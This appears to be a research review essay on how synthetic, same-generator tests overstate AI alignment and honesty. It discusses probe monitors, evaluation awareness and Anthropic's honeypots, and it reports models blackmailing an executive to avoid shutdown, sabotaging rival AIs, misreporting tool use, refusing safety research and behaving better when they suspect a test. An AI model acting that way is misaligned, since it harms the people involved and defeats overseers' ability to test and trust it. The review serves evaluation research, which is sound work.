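Repetition seems to cause part of the bias. For each model, the researchers compared the 50 texts most similar to its other texts with the 50 least similar, using MetricX-QE to score the translations. GPT-4.1's bias was −0.296 on the most similar texts and −0.195 on the least similar. Gemini's went from −0.240 to −0.170, and Claude's from −0.205 to slightly above zero.

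Some of this repetition was a malfunction. 22.3% of Gemini's texts repeated the same short phrases over and over, and Gemini was better than the other two models at turning its own broken texts into normal English. A set of English conversations about honesty should seldom contain such text, so this part of the advantage probably wouldn't carry over.

They also found that a text was easier to translate when a model wrote it together with its translation than when the model wrote only the text. This might apply to the invented developer's generator, which also writes both sides of the conversation and so may choose situations in which an honest reply is easy to give. A test from the same generator would then leave out the difficult cases.

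### The advantage in languages the models know well

Self-bias was much smaller in languages the models know well. When the models wrote their texts in English and translated them into Bemba or Aymara, the bias from writing the test was between −0.08 and 0.05. Xu and colleagues also had the models write open-ended questions like those people ask in Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, then answer them and score the answers. In English and Korean, self-bias was near zero for Gemini and Claude. GPT-4.1's was about −0.21 in both languages, almost the same as in Bemba, although Xu and colleagues describe the self-bias in English and Korean as near zero.

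Near-perfect scores can also hide an advantage. In Chinese-to-English translation, most average scores were above 5.9 out of 6. Each model still did best on its own test, but by no more than 0.05 points. The invented assistant's 96% similarly leaves little room for a higher score.

Measured by chrF, each model's English texts showed no clear resemblance to one another, even though source classifiers can usually identify which model wrote an English text. A fingerprint can therefore be easy to detect and still help the model little on a particular task. This is expected in translation, because a model that knows English well can translate anyone's English. The result is less reassuring about honesty, because training may have linked honest behaviour to the fingerprint.

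### Models that write exam questions and answers

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured a similar advantage on maths questions and on a broad test of language understanding. Their method controls for difficulty. For each test, they divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models:

R = accuracy of the model / average accuracy of the reference models

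The self-bias is R on the test that the model wrote minus R on an established human-written benchmark. If a model writes easy questions, they are easy for the reference models too, so the ratio R need not change. R rises only if the questions are especially easy for the model that wrote them.

The self-bias averaged 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding across seven models. These are differences between ratios, not percentage points. For example, if the reference models average 60% on both tests and a model also gets 60% on the human-written test, a bias of 0.103 means that it gets about 66% on its own test.

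Data contamination makes the self-bias estimates for individual models less accurate. Yuan and colleagues found that it inflated some models' scores on the human benchmarks, which makes their self-bias look too small. Because those models were also reference models, the other models' self-bias looks too large.

The researchers then estimated how much of the bias came from wording, choice of questions and the answer key. To test wording, they had each model rephrase the human questions and kept the human answers. The bias was 0.021 in maths and 0.006 in language understanding. To test choice of questions, they kept each model's own questions but had another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, rephrase and answer them. The bias was 0.025 in maths and 0.008 in language understanding. To test the answer key, they used human questions and marked each model against its own earlier answers. This gave the largest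 biases, 0.092 in maths and 0.055 in language understanding.

So most of the advantage came from the answer key. A model that gets a question wrong when writing the key often makes the same mistake when taking the test, and gets credit for it. Wording and choice of questions together come to 0.045 in maths and 0.014 in language understanding, or about 3 points and 1 point in the example with 60% accuracy. These estimates are rough because the three parts add up to more than the total, so they must overlap, and because o3-mini's rephrasing may have left some of the original fingerprint.

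An honesty test has no answer key in this sense, but if the same generator wrote the training answers and the marking instructions, the model could gain marks for any mistaken standard of honesty it learned from those answers.

### Why these figures don't transfer directly

In both studies, the model being tested had written the test. The invented assistant has only learned from the generator that wrote its test. Its advantage could be smaller because it probably shares only some of the generator's mistakes and gaps in knowledge. But it could also be larger, because the assistant trained on 9,500 messages much like those in the test, each with the desired reply, and Gemini and the others did not. The figures for self-written tests are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for the assistant's advantage.

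Studies that train a model on synthetic text and test it on human text come closer to measuring the effect of a shared author. They usually find that synthetic training data is less useful than human data. For example, *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) reports this for question answering and story completion, even when the generated text was more varied than the human text.

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, tested mixtures of human and synthetic training data on eight datasets, four for checking claims against a source and four for answering questions about a text. GPT-3.5 wrote synthetic examples based on the same source texts, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on fixed-size training sets with different shares of human examples. Replacing up to 90% of the human examples lowered accuracy only slightly, but replacing the last 10% lowered it much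 more. In training sets of 5,000, including 125 human examples (2.5%) reliably gave better results than including none. On one dataset, adding 200 human examples helped as much as adding more than 17,000 synthetic ones.

The 125 human examples may have helped because they were written by humans, or because they made the model familiar with the people and instructions behind the test. Ashok and May tested only on human examples from the same eight datasets, which they list as a limitation, so the 125 examples came from the same source as the test, much like the questions that Geva and colleagues moved into training. Testing on human examples from a different source would show which explanation is right.

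### Probes trained on synthetic conversations

Some of the closest evidence comes from activation probes, small classifiers that read a language model's activations and flag certain conversations. Developers can use them as safety monitors that need little compute, and often train them on synthetic text because real examples are scarce. Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random conversation it should flag than to a random one it shouldn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

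Training a probe on a single generator's text does not always produce a shortcut that fails on other text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect situations in which a mistake could do serious harm, using conversations written by GPT-4o. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91 on six other datasets, five of which contained natural text.

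The researchers had tried to prevent shortcuts, though. GPT-4o's first attempts relied too much on particular words, so they had it invent situations before writing the messages, and removed examples whose label could be guessed from words such as "minor". GPT-4o also labelled the test conversations, so although people had written most of the text in them, the labels reflected the same idea of high stakes as the training data. Human reviewers largely agreed with those labels.

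The probes still had some weaknesses. One flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Adding as few as 32 examples from the datasets used for testing clearly improved the probes. Within GPT-4o's own text, probes trained on one language, tone, length or style worked about equally well on the others. These tests on one generator's text did not reveal that the probes would do worse on a dataset about mental health than almost all the language-model monitors used for comparison.

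A newer study allows a more direct comparison between synthetic and real tests. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Each concept covered four to six kinds of conversation, such as medical dialogues or questions about a supplied document. Checkervarty trained a probe on one kind and tested it on the others, first within sets by a single generator and then within existing datasets. The median AUROCs were:

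| Concept | Generated conversations | Existing datasets |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Transfer looked better in the generated sets than in the existing datasets for all three concepts. A developer with only generated conversations would conclude that an instruction probe works moderately well on new kinds of conversation, while the existing datasets suggest that it does little better than guessing. A shared generator would produce this pattern if it made different situations more alike than they are.

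But the comparison wasn't designed to test that, and other explanations are possible. The existing datasets differ from one another in format, length and origin as well as author. Some also contain replies from templates or language models, so the right-hand column doesn't represent only human writing. Checkervarty focuses mainly on the order of the three concepts, which is the same in both columns.

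The study also compared four generators, giving each the same detailed descriptions of the kinds of conversation in the test. For the concept of following instructions, probes trained on 590 conversations by DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached an AUROC of 0.932 on the existing datasets, compared with 0.710 for probes trained on Nemotron's. For the other two concepts, the four generators' results were within about 0.05 of one another.

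With a shorter prompt that didn't describe the test, more training data from Llama made instruction probes worse. Their AUROC fell from 0.778 with 80 conversations to 0.712 with 590, though it rose for probes trained on text from the other three generators. The Llama probe may have come to rely on features peculiar to Llama's conversations, in which case a test written by Llama might have shown no decline.

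### The experiment that is missing

No research preprint seems to include an experiment that changes only the test's generator while keeping the disposition and the scenarios fixed, though someone may have described one on a forum or run one inside a company. The second test by Askin and colleagues changed more than the generator, and Bakman and colleagues reworded their questions with a closely related model.

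Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2025), in *RoSE*, came closest in design. They had six open models write training and test examples in 11 languages for three tasks: classifying sentiment, topics and the intentions behind requests. For each generator, they trained a small classifier on its examples and tested it on the other five generators' examples and on human ones. They wanted to find the best generator when no human test exists, so they chose the one whose classifier had the highest average score on the other generators' tests. In 20 of 33 cases, that generator's classifier also scored highest on the human test.

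The reported average leaves out each classifier's score on its own generator's test, which is needed to measure the advantage of a shared author. All six models wrote test examples, so these scores should take little extra effort to calculate. Even then, the results would cover only ordinary classification tasks, and each generator would have chosen its own content.

Their results also show a limit to testing with other generators. Each generator had received ten human examples per category to imitate. Without them, the classifiers' F1 on the human tests fell by an average of 8.45 percentage points, and the average over other generators' tests poorly predicted which generator was best. Three simpler methods predicted this better. Tests from several models can therefore agree with one another and still be unrepresentative of human text.

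A direct experiment on honesty could start from a fixed list of scenarios, with two generators, A and B, each writing a user's message for every scenario. The researchers would train one model on A's conversations and another on B's, covering the same separate set of training scenarios, and test both models on both sets of messages. If s(A, B) is the score of the model trained on A's data and tested on B's messages, the average advantage of a shared author is

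½ [s(A, A) + s(B, B) − s(A, B) − s(B, A)]

Suppose the model trained on A's data scores 96% on A's messages and 84% on B's, while the model trained on B's data scores 88% on A's and 94% on B's. The advantage from a shared author is then ½(96 + 94 − 84 − 88), or 9 points. One generator may write an easier test or better training data, but either would raise the scores with and without a shared author equally, so the effect cancels out.

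Habits that both generators share would also cancel out, so the result would probably understate the difference between a same-generator test and real use. The researchers could estimate the rest of that difference by also testing both models on messages people write for the same scenarios.

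## What happened when alignment training data resembled the alignment tests?

Anthropic's published work on its Claude models does not include such an experiment, but *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) covers a related case. It compares training on synthetic scenarios very similar to those in the company's tests with training on other synthetic data that resembled the tests much less.

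The tests were honeypots, scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave. In the best known, the model handles email for a fictional company and learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. It can then threaten to expose the affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the report, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in up to 96% of runs. The other two honeypots tempt the model to sabotage a competing AI's research and to frame a user for serious crimes.

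Kutasov and colleagues trace the problem to a gap in the safety data Anthropic used to train the Claude 4 models, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary chats without tools. When given a company inbox, the models apparently fell back on what they had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave, probably from science fiction. In one sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

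### Training on scenarios like the tests

The researchers first tried training on conversations that closely resembled the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of new honeypots, each of which gave the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The model responded to each one, and a judge discarded every response that chose the unethical option. This left about 10,000 conversations, or 30 million tokens. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on them reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over the three honeypot tests.

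This may be partly because the model was learning from its own responses. It already resisted most of the time, so these responses were fairly probable under its existing weights, which left little error for training to reduce.

The researchers then added an instruction to the system prompt while the model generated responses, and removed it before training. The most effective version told the model to admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules but leave final decisions to humans. The responses still resisted the temptation, but gave ethical reasons for doing so. In an example without the instruction, an assistant that assessed damaged ships wrote mostly about a rival system and its own goals before declining to sabotage the rival. In an example with the instruction, an assistant that could have altered performance data wrote that this would be falsification,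 and looked for a proper way to challenge the unfair comparison.

Training on these responses cut misbehaviour to about 3%, and expanding the training set to 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%. The researchers repeated some measurements with every dataset reduced to 8,000 conversations and got similar results. Since the kind of scenario stayed the same throughout, the improvement from 15% to 3% came from the responses.

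Kutasov and colleagues ran an older version of Anthropic's automated audit on models trained on the smaller and larger sets of honeypots, and report that this training did not reduce misaligned behaviour there. In the audit, one language model plays users and simulates tools in several hundred scenarios, many of them quite unlike the honeypots, and a judge scores the conversations. A developer who ran only the honeypots would have concluded that the problem was almost solved. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

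### Who wrote the honeypots and the audit?

This looks like the failure that a shared generator might cause, but the authorship of the tests points the other way.

People apparently wrote most of the three honeypot tests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report Anthropic released with that model, describes them as "handbuilt" and expert-designed. Anthropic ran about 52,000 prompts from these tests on each model, so many must be repeats or variations, and it is unclear whether Claude helped write any of them. One character in the blackmail test is surnamed Chen, the first name on a list that Kutasov and colleagues told Claude to avoid in its synthetic documents. This might be a sign that a model helped write the test, but Chen is also a very common surname.

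The audit contains much more of Claude's writing. For the Sonnet 4.5 audit, Anthropic's researchers devised and briefly described about 400 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.1 then wrote the messages and simulated the tools, typically sending at least 60 queries per scenario. A separate copy of Opus 4.1 rejected obviously unrealistic messages, and Opus 4.1 also scored the results. Anthropic used Claude models in its earlier audits too, so a Claude model very probably wrote the messages in the version that Kutasov and colleagues used.

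Training on Claude's honeypots improved behaviour on tests written mostly by people, but not on a test written largely by Claude. If the model had learned to behave well only when the text read like Claude's, we would expect the opposite. The structure of the scenarios explains the result better, because the training data and the honeypot tests both combine a strong goal with a convenient unethical way to achieve it.

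This still doesn't establish that the model learned a shortcut based on structure. The audit covers many kinds of misbehaviour that the honeypots do not. In one scenario, a user of a coding assistant asks for chemistry advice and gradually reveals an illegal drug operation. A model could avoid blackmail however the scenario is structured and still answer the chemistry questions.

### Data that looked unlike the tests

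Kutasov and colleagues got better results with a dataset they call "difficult advice". In these conversations the user faces the ethical dilemma, and the assistant only gives advice. In a randomly chosen example, the security architect of a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act more often without human approval. The assistant has no inbox, no goal of its own to protect and no opportunity to blackmail anyone. It analyses the problem but declines to name a threshold, and recommends that the operations team and executives decide.

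Claude wrote these conversations in several steps. It drew principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave, and invented scenarios to test them. It wrote a prompt for each scenario, reviewed it and rewrote it. It then wrote a response under an instruction to follow the constitution, and another copy of Claude rewrote that response to fit the constitution better. The table compares the resulting dataset with the honeypots:

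| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | none | 22% |
| Honeypots, misbehaviour filtered out | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, responses with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, prompts not rewritten | about 3 million | 2% |
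| Difficult advice, responses not rewritten | about 3 million | 19% |

Training on the advice data matched the best honeypot result with about 1/28 as many tokens. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in the audit, ahead of both honeypot-trained models.

Training on documents and stories helped as well. Claude generated blog posts, podcast transcripts, academic papers and other texts that discuss the constitution. The researchers trained a base model on these documents and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then on ordinary chats so that it could hold a conversation. The blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents and stories. These rates are not comparable with those in the table, because the blackmail test is only one of the three honeypots and the models had much less safety training.

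Many of the stories described an AI having an ordinary but challenging conversation with a user, with narration that explained its thoughts. The stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. In a smaller experiment, training a model only on stories written by a base model also reduced misbehaviour significantly. The benefits of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, both on the honeypots and in a lightweight version of the audit.

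These results count against the view that a shared generator prevents a disposition from transferring. The advice conversations came from one family of models and must carry its fingerprint, but they changed how the model acted when it handled a company's email on its own. The training data and the tests differ in format, the assistant's role and the kind of decision. If the model had learned to behave well mainly on messages like those in the training data, the tests should have shown little improvement.

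### Structure, quality and authorship

The experiments are less informative about how much authorship matters, because the datasets differ in several ways at once. The advice responses went through a rewriting step that the honeypot responses did not. Without that step, training on the advice data cut misbehaviour only to 19%, even though a model instructed to follow the constitution still wrote the responses. Training on the honeypot responses, which resembled the test and were written under a similar kind of instruction, cut it to about 3%. The honeypot set was also about ten times larger, which may account for some of the difference.

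The structure of a conversation also mattered when the user's messages stayed the same. Anthropic had a set of reinforcement learning exercises in which users made harmful requests in a plain chat. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools that were useless for the request, and made the system prompts longer and more varied. Mixing in the modified exercises made behaviour on the honeypots improve faster, by a small but significant amount. The same people or models had written the users' messages in both versions, so the gain came from the tool descriptions and system prompts.

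Only the step that rewrote the advice prompts deliberately targeted something like a generator fingerprint. The researchers had noticed that the user messages Claude wrote began with "Hi there", introduced the user by name, were long and well organised, and gave too much background. Studies of simulated users found similar faults. The researchers asked Claude to make the messages sound more like a real person's. Misbehaviour was about 1% with this step and 2% without it, a difference within the margin of error.

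The fingerprint in the prompts may still be harmful. The honeypots mainly test what the model does with emails and tools, so they're a poor way to find out whether the model treats real users differently from Claude's imaginary ones. The invented developer needs to know that, and would have to repeat the comparison with natural prompts from people who want praise. The rewriting also can't have removed the fingerprint completely, since Claude did it. In the power grid example, the user still explains the background in several tidy paragraphs.

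Kutasov and colleagues also never had another company's model write the advice conversations, so we can't tell whether a different model would have made them more or less effective. They trained Claude models mostly on Claude's text, which is already close to those models' own style. Training a model on an unrelated generator's text might make the behaviour more dependent on context, as happened when GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers from Qwen's responses instead of its own.

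If Claude helped write the honeypot tests, the shared fingerprint could have helped the advice data transfer. The fingerprint can't have been enough by itself, because the filtered honeypot responses also came from Claude and had only a small effect. The better responses might still have worked less well on a test with no trace of Claude's writing. An experiment with two generators, like the one outlined for honesty, could test this if it included honeypots that people wrote without a language model's help.

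### Training documents from one set of models, questions from another

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used different models to generate the training data and the test. They wanted to know whether a model behaves worse because its training data contains so much text about misbehaving AIs. They pre-trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models and varied only the training data's content about AI.

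Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 questions from texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles, blog posts and podcasts, and the other 1,503 from textbook chapters.

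Six models from other developers then wrote news articles, research papers, film summaries and other documents based on the article questions. For each question, they wrote an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI takes the aligned action and as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The researchers had no documents written for the textbook questions, so that they could check whether a model had merely learned the answers to particular questions. The documents made up about 1% of the training data of the models that received them.

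| Documents added throughout training | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AIs taking the aligned action | 9% | 6% |
| AIs taking the misaligned action | 51% | 40% |

The aligned documents were about as effective on the withheld questions as on the questions they came from, reducing the rate of misaligned choices by 36 percentage points on one set and 34 on the other. The models had therefore learned something more general than the answers to 2,671 questions. The advantage remained after fine-tuning on more than two million ordinary conversations. When a system prompt told the fine-tuned models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on aligned documents chose the misaligned action for 9% of the article questions and 7% of the textbook questions. The model trained without them did so for 34% and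 31%.

When the researchers spread the misaligned documents throughout training, the documents had a small effect on answers to the article questions and none on answers to the withheld textbook questions. But misaligned choices rose to 74% on the article questions and 68% on the textbook questions when the researchers added misaligned documents only at the end of training. Whether the documents affected answers to the textbook questions seems to have depended on when they appeared in training.

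Claude wrote the questions and other models wrote the documents, so a large improvement evidently doesn't require the training data and the test to have the same author. But the separation is imperfect, because the other models based their documents on Claude's questions and probably reused some of the situations and phrases in them. The textbook questions reduce this problem but don't remove it, since Claude also wrote those, from texts on the same subject and in the same two-choice format. The check is stronger evidence against memorisation of individual questions than against dependence on one author's idea of a dilemma.

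Other parts of the study suggest that resemblance to the test mattered. Two collections of fiction about admirable AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, were much less effective than the documents. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the documents' similarity to the test questions may be the main reason. They also note that stories devote many words to plot and scenery, and that small models may generalize poorly from the example of a good companion to a decision about sabotage.

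Kutasov and colleagues had more success with stories, but they used more capable models, wrote some stories to illustrate the constitution or healthy ways of thinking, and combined many of them with other documents. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, but they leave it unclear when fiction is enough.

Tice and colleagues also gave their models a personality questionnaire separate from their own test. The aligned documents somewhat lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but had little effect on broader traits such as agreeableness. The researchers conclude that the documents may have a fairly narrow effect on general personality. That may not be a failure of transfer, because an AI can stop choosing sabotage without becoming more agreeable. All these measurements are multiple-choice answers from small models, which don't show how the models would act with real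 tools or users.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic trained only two of its released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on the synthetic honeypots. According to the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic never trained that model on prompts resembling honeypots, and instead used data in which users ask for help with situations where unethical behaviour would be convenient.

Both approaches produced nearly perfect scores on the tests. In about 52,000 runs of the honeypots, Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action twice, and Opus 4.5 had a failure rate of 0%. Sonnet 4.5 often recognised these scenarios as tests, which makes its score harder to interpret. Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from the honeypot training data, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the later Claude 4.6 models.

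This fits the experiments on Sonnet 4, but it is weaker evidence because the two released models differ in much more than their honeypot data. Opus 4.5 is larger and newer, and Anthropic had improved its other training data and rewards by then. Sonnet 4.5 scored more than 50% better than Sonnet 4 on the audit's main measure of misaligned behaviour, so training on honeypots did not prevent other changes from broadly improving the model.

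Anthropic also trained Haiku 4.5 on the honeypots, yet in the Opus 4.5 audit it had the lowest rate of misaligned behaviour of any earlier Claude model. Opus 4.5 did significantly better still, but a model trained on honeypots can evidently do well on a much wider range of scenarios if the rest of its training is good.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the messages and scored the conversations in that audit, so it may have favoured other Claude models. Anthropic therefore also ran 362 investigations per model with a version of its public auditing tool, using both Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to write the messages and judges from three companies to score the conversations. A preview of Opus 4.5 consistently had the best safety scores, with close competition mainly from Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. The Claude models' lead over other companies' models therefore doesn't seem to depend on having Claude as the only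 author and judge. Anthropic averaged the results over both authors, so they don't show whether Claude models did better when Claude wrote the messages.

Outside tests did not find the same gap between the two models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models working as coding assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models tested, which included Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5. Both often refused to help with the research, which is a different fault. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used new scenarios designed to find failures. In these, later Claude models still sometimes interfered with an experiment without permission, though they told the researchers what they had done.

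Anthropic also has some evidence from handwritten prompts on flattery, the invented developer's problem. It tested Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy with four synthetic sets of prompts and one smaller handwritten set, and the model was significantly less sycophantic than earlier models on both kinds. The improvement was therefore not confined to model-written prompts, although the handwritten set also differed from most of the synthetic ones in subject, since it focused on users with severe mental illness or delusions.

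For Opus 4.5, Anthropic also used real conversations that users had sent in as feedback. It selected ones in which users seemed disconnected from reality and earlier Claude models had gone along with them. It removed the system prompt, had newer models regenerate 260 of the replies, and used Claude Opus 4.1 to judge whether the new replies were sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 was less sycophantic than Opus 4.5 on this test, although Opus 4.5's sycophancy had reached "a new low" in the audit, where Claude wrote the users' messages.

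A developer with only the synthetic audit would therefore have picked the wrong model for these users. The real conversations were difficult cases and often included earlier replies that had already encouraged the user, so Claude's way of writing may not be the cause. Anthropic attributes the result to having trained Haiku 4.5 to push back strongly, sometimes harshly, and then trained Opus 4.5 to be gentler. That change may have done little harm with the audit's simulated users and more with real people who had spent a whole conversation hearing that they were right.

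## Can a model recognise a generated test as a test?

A model can also do well on a generated test because it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic found an example while auditing Claude Sonnet 4.5 for political sycophancy. A language model playing the user repeatedly stated a strong opinion, got a nuanced reply and immediately switched to the opposite view. The third time, Claude objected that people don't change their minds this way and said it thought the user was testing it.

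Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, or its tendency to say so. A model can use a shortcut based on the generator's style without any concept of a test, whereas an evaluation-aware model connects the message with grading and gives the answer it predicts a grader will prefer.

Having a person or an unrelated generator write the test should make a shortcut learned from one generator's conversations less useful. The model may still treat the input as a likely test, because anything that looks like a test can prompt this, even if the model has never trained on text from the test's author.

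Suppose the model takes a share t of test prompts for tests, and a share u of real prompts. If its honesty depends only on this suspicion, with a rate of h₁ when it suspects a test and h₀ when it doesn't, the test overstates its honesty in real use by

(t − u)(h₁ − h₀)

The shortcut formula has the same form, with u = q, and with t = 1 because every test prompt carries the fingerprint. So awareness inflates a score only if the model classifies test prompts as possible tests more often than it does real users' prompts, and behaves better when it classifies a prompt that way.

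### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has estimated t and u for one of its models, using a method called Deployment Simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues start from ChatGPT conversations whose users let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They remove identifying details, pick a user message at random and delete everything after it. A new model then writes the next reply. The user's side of the conversation is therefore real, even though the new model has no users yet.

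To compare rates of awareness, the researchers collected GPT-5.2's replies in real conversations, replayed conversations and six traditional sets of tests. Separate GPT-5.2 calls classified each transcript as coming from real use or an evaluation. Monitors also searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for any reasoning about oversight.

| Transcripts | Judged to be an evaluation | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
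|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| MonorepoBench (programming) | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions and answers) | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |

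If the first column measures suspicion, t − u is about 0.94, close to its maximum. But a model may recognise a test when asked and still not reason about being tested while working. GPT-5.2 almost never reasoned about oversight while solving the maths problems.

The experiment provides little evidence about generators, because people wrote the AIME problems and GPT-5.2 recognised them as readily as the rest. In its explanations, it mostly cited obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for evaluations involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

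The real and replayed conversations were also easy to match because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations that users had originally had with GPT-5.2, so only the last reply was new. When a new model continues an older model's conversation, the earlier replies will be in a different style from its own. This comparison doesn't show whether the new model would then identify the conversation as a possible test.

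Replaying conversations gives useful forecasts of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but some errors were much larger. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. For that model, the forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change in only 11 of 20 categories of misbehaviour, but in 8 of the 11 whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The method also can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. Flattery is common enough to measure this way, but blackmail is too rare, so developers will go on inventing scenarios to test for it.

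### Cues in the task and cues in the environment

What the model is asked to do can reveal that a scenario is invented, and so can the behaviour of the simulated users and tools. Souly and colleagues call these the task and the environment, and their experiment changes one without changing the other.

The researchers started from real coding sessions in which UK AI Security Institute staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. A language model summarised the task in each session. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then simulated a new session around the same ordinary task, writing the user's messages and the output of the tools. The researchers showed other models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. Most did worse than chance. The best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

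The models were much better at telling simulated sessions from real ones when the simulated session contained an opportunity to sabotage safety research. They often explained that the situation was more sensitive and higher-stakes than those in the real sessions. So the unusual plot helped them recognise the test, while the Claude-written text helped little, even when the model judging it was another Claude model.

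Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to separating generated text from unrealistic plots, but its result may not extend to the invented developer's test. The researchers copied Claude Code's tools and request structure, so much of each simulated transcript was realistic by design. The models also had no examples to learn from. Source classifiers given examples easily separate simulated users from real ones, and fine-tuning on 9,500 of a generator's conversations provides plenty.

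A realistic environment also takes work. Sonnet 4.5 compared transcripts of the sabotage scenarios from the original and improved versions of the auditing tool, and judged the original's to be more like an evaluation 74% of the time. OpenAI also had to improve its simulator when it replayed 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions with GPT-5.4 making up the tools' output. Another copy of GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated ending to each session and tried to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the level of guessing, once the simulator could consult the original session, the code, a database of real tool output and read-only versions of network services. Model-written text can evidently pass as real when it stays close to real records.

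Souly and colleagues also argue that suspicion caused by the task may do less harm than it seems. If real users set the same tasks, the model would be just as suspicious of them, and t − u would be zero. This argument is more useful for tests of flattery than for tests of sabotage, because real people ask for opinions on their novels every day. Such a request gives the model no evidence that it is being tested, so any difference in suspicion would have to come from the way the generator writes.

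### Format and wording

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked whether models' apparent awareness of being tested is only a response to format. They first had 37 open models classify 500 chat transcripts as evaluation or real use. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Fine-tuning a base model to follow instructions raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, while making a model ten times larger raised it by about 0.07.

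They then used 5,733 prompts that crossed format with purpose, so that some evaluation prompts looked casual and some prompts from ordinary use looked like benchmark questions. The best AUROC fell to 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B's fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to guessing. Gemma 2 9B and similar models had been treating anything that looked like a benchmark as a test, so they correctly labelled over 90% of the evaluation prompts in benchmark format but almost none of the ordinary prompts in that format.

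On another set of questions, rewording lowered Gemma's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on activations from the original wording still had an AUROC of at least 0.98. Nayan and colleagues conclude that the models represent the difference between testing and use independently of format. However, the rewording preserved the meaning of the questions, so the probe may have detected their content.

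A generator's fingerprint includes wording as well as format. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the wording. They had GPT-5 write 100 pairs of paragraphs, one in the style of an AI researcher (technical vocabulary, long sentences, citations) and the other in the style of an ordinary user. They then asked several models whether they were in an evaluation or talking to a real user.

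The researcher's style raised the share of "evaluation" answers by 13 to 27 percentage points for every model and system prompt. Even when the system prompt told the models they were deployed, they answered "evaluation" 15% to 55% of the time. Wording can clearly cancel much of the deployment prompt's effect, but Baek and colleagues go a little far in saying that it can override the system prompt, since the deployment prompt still produced the lowest rates.

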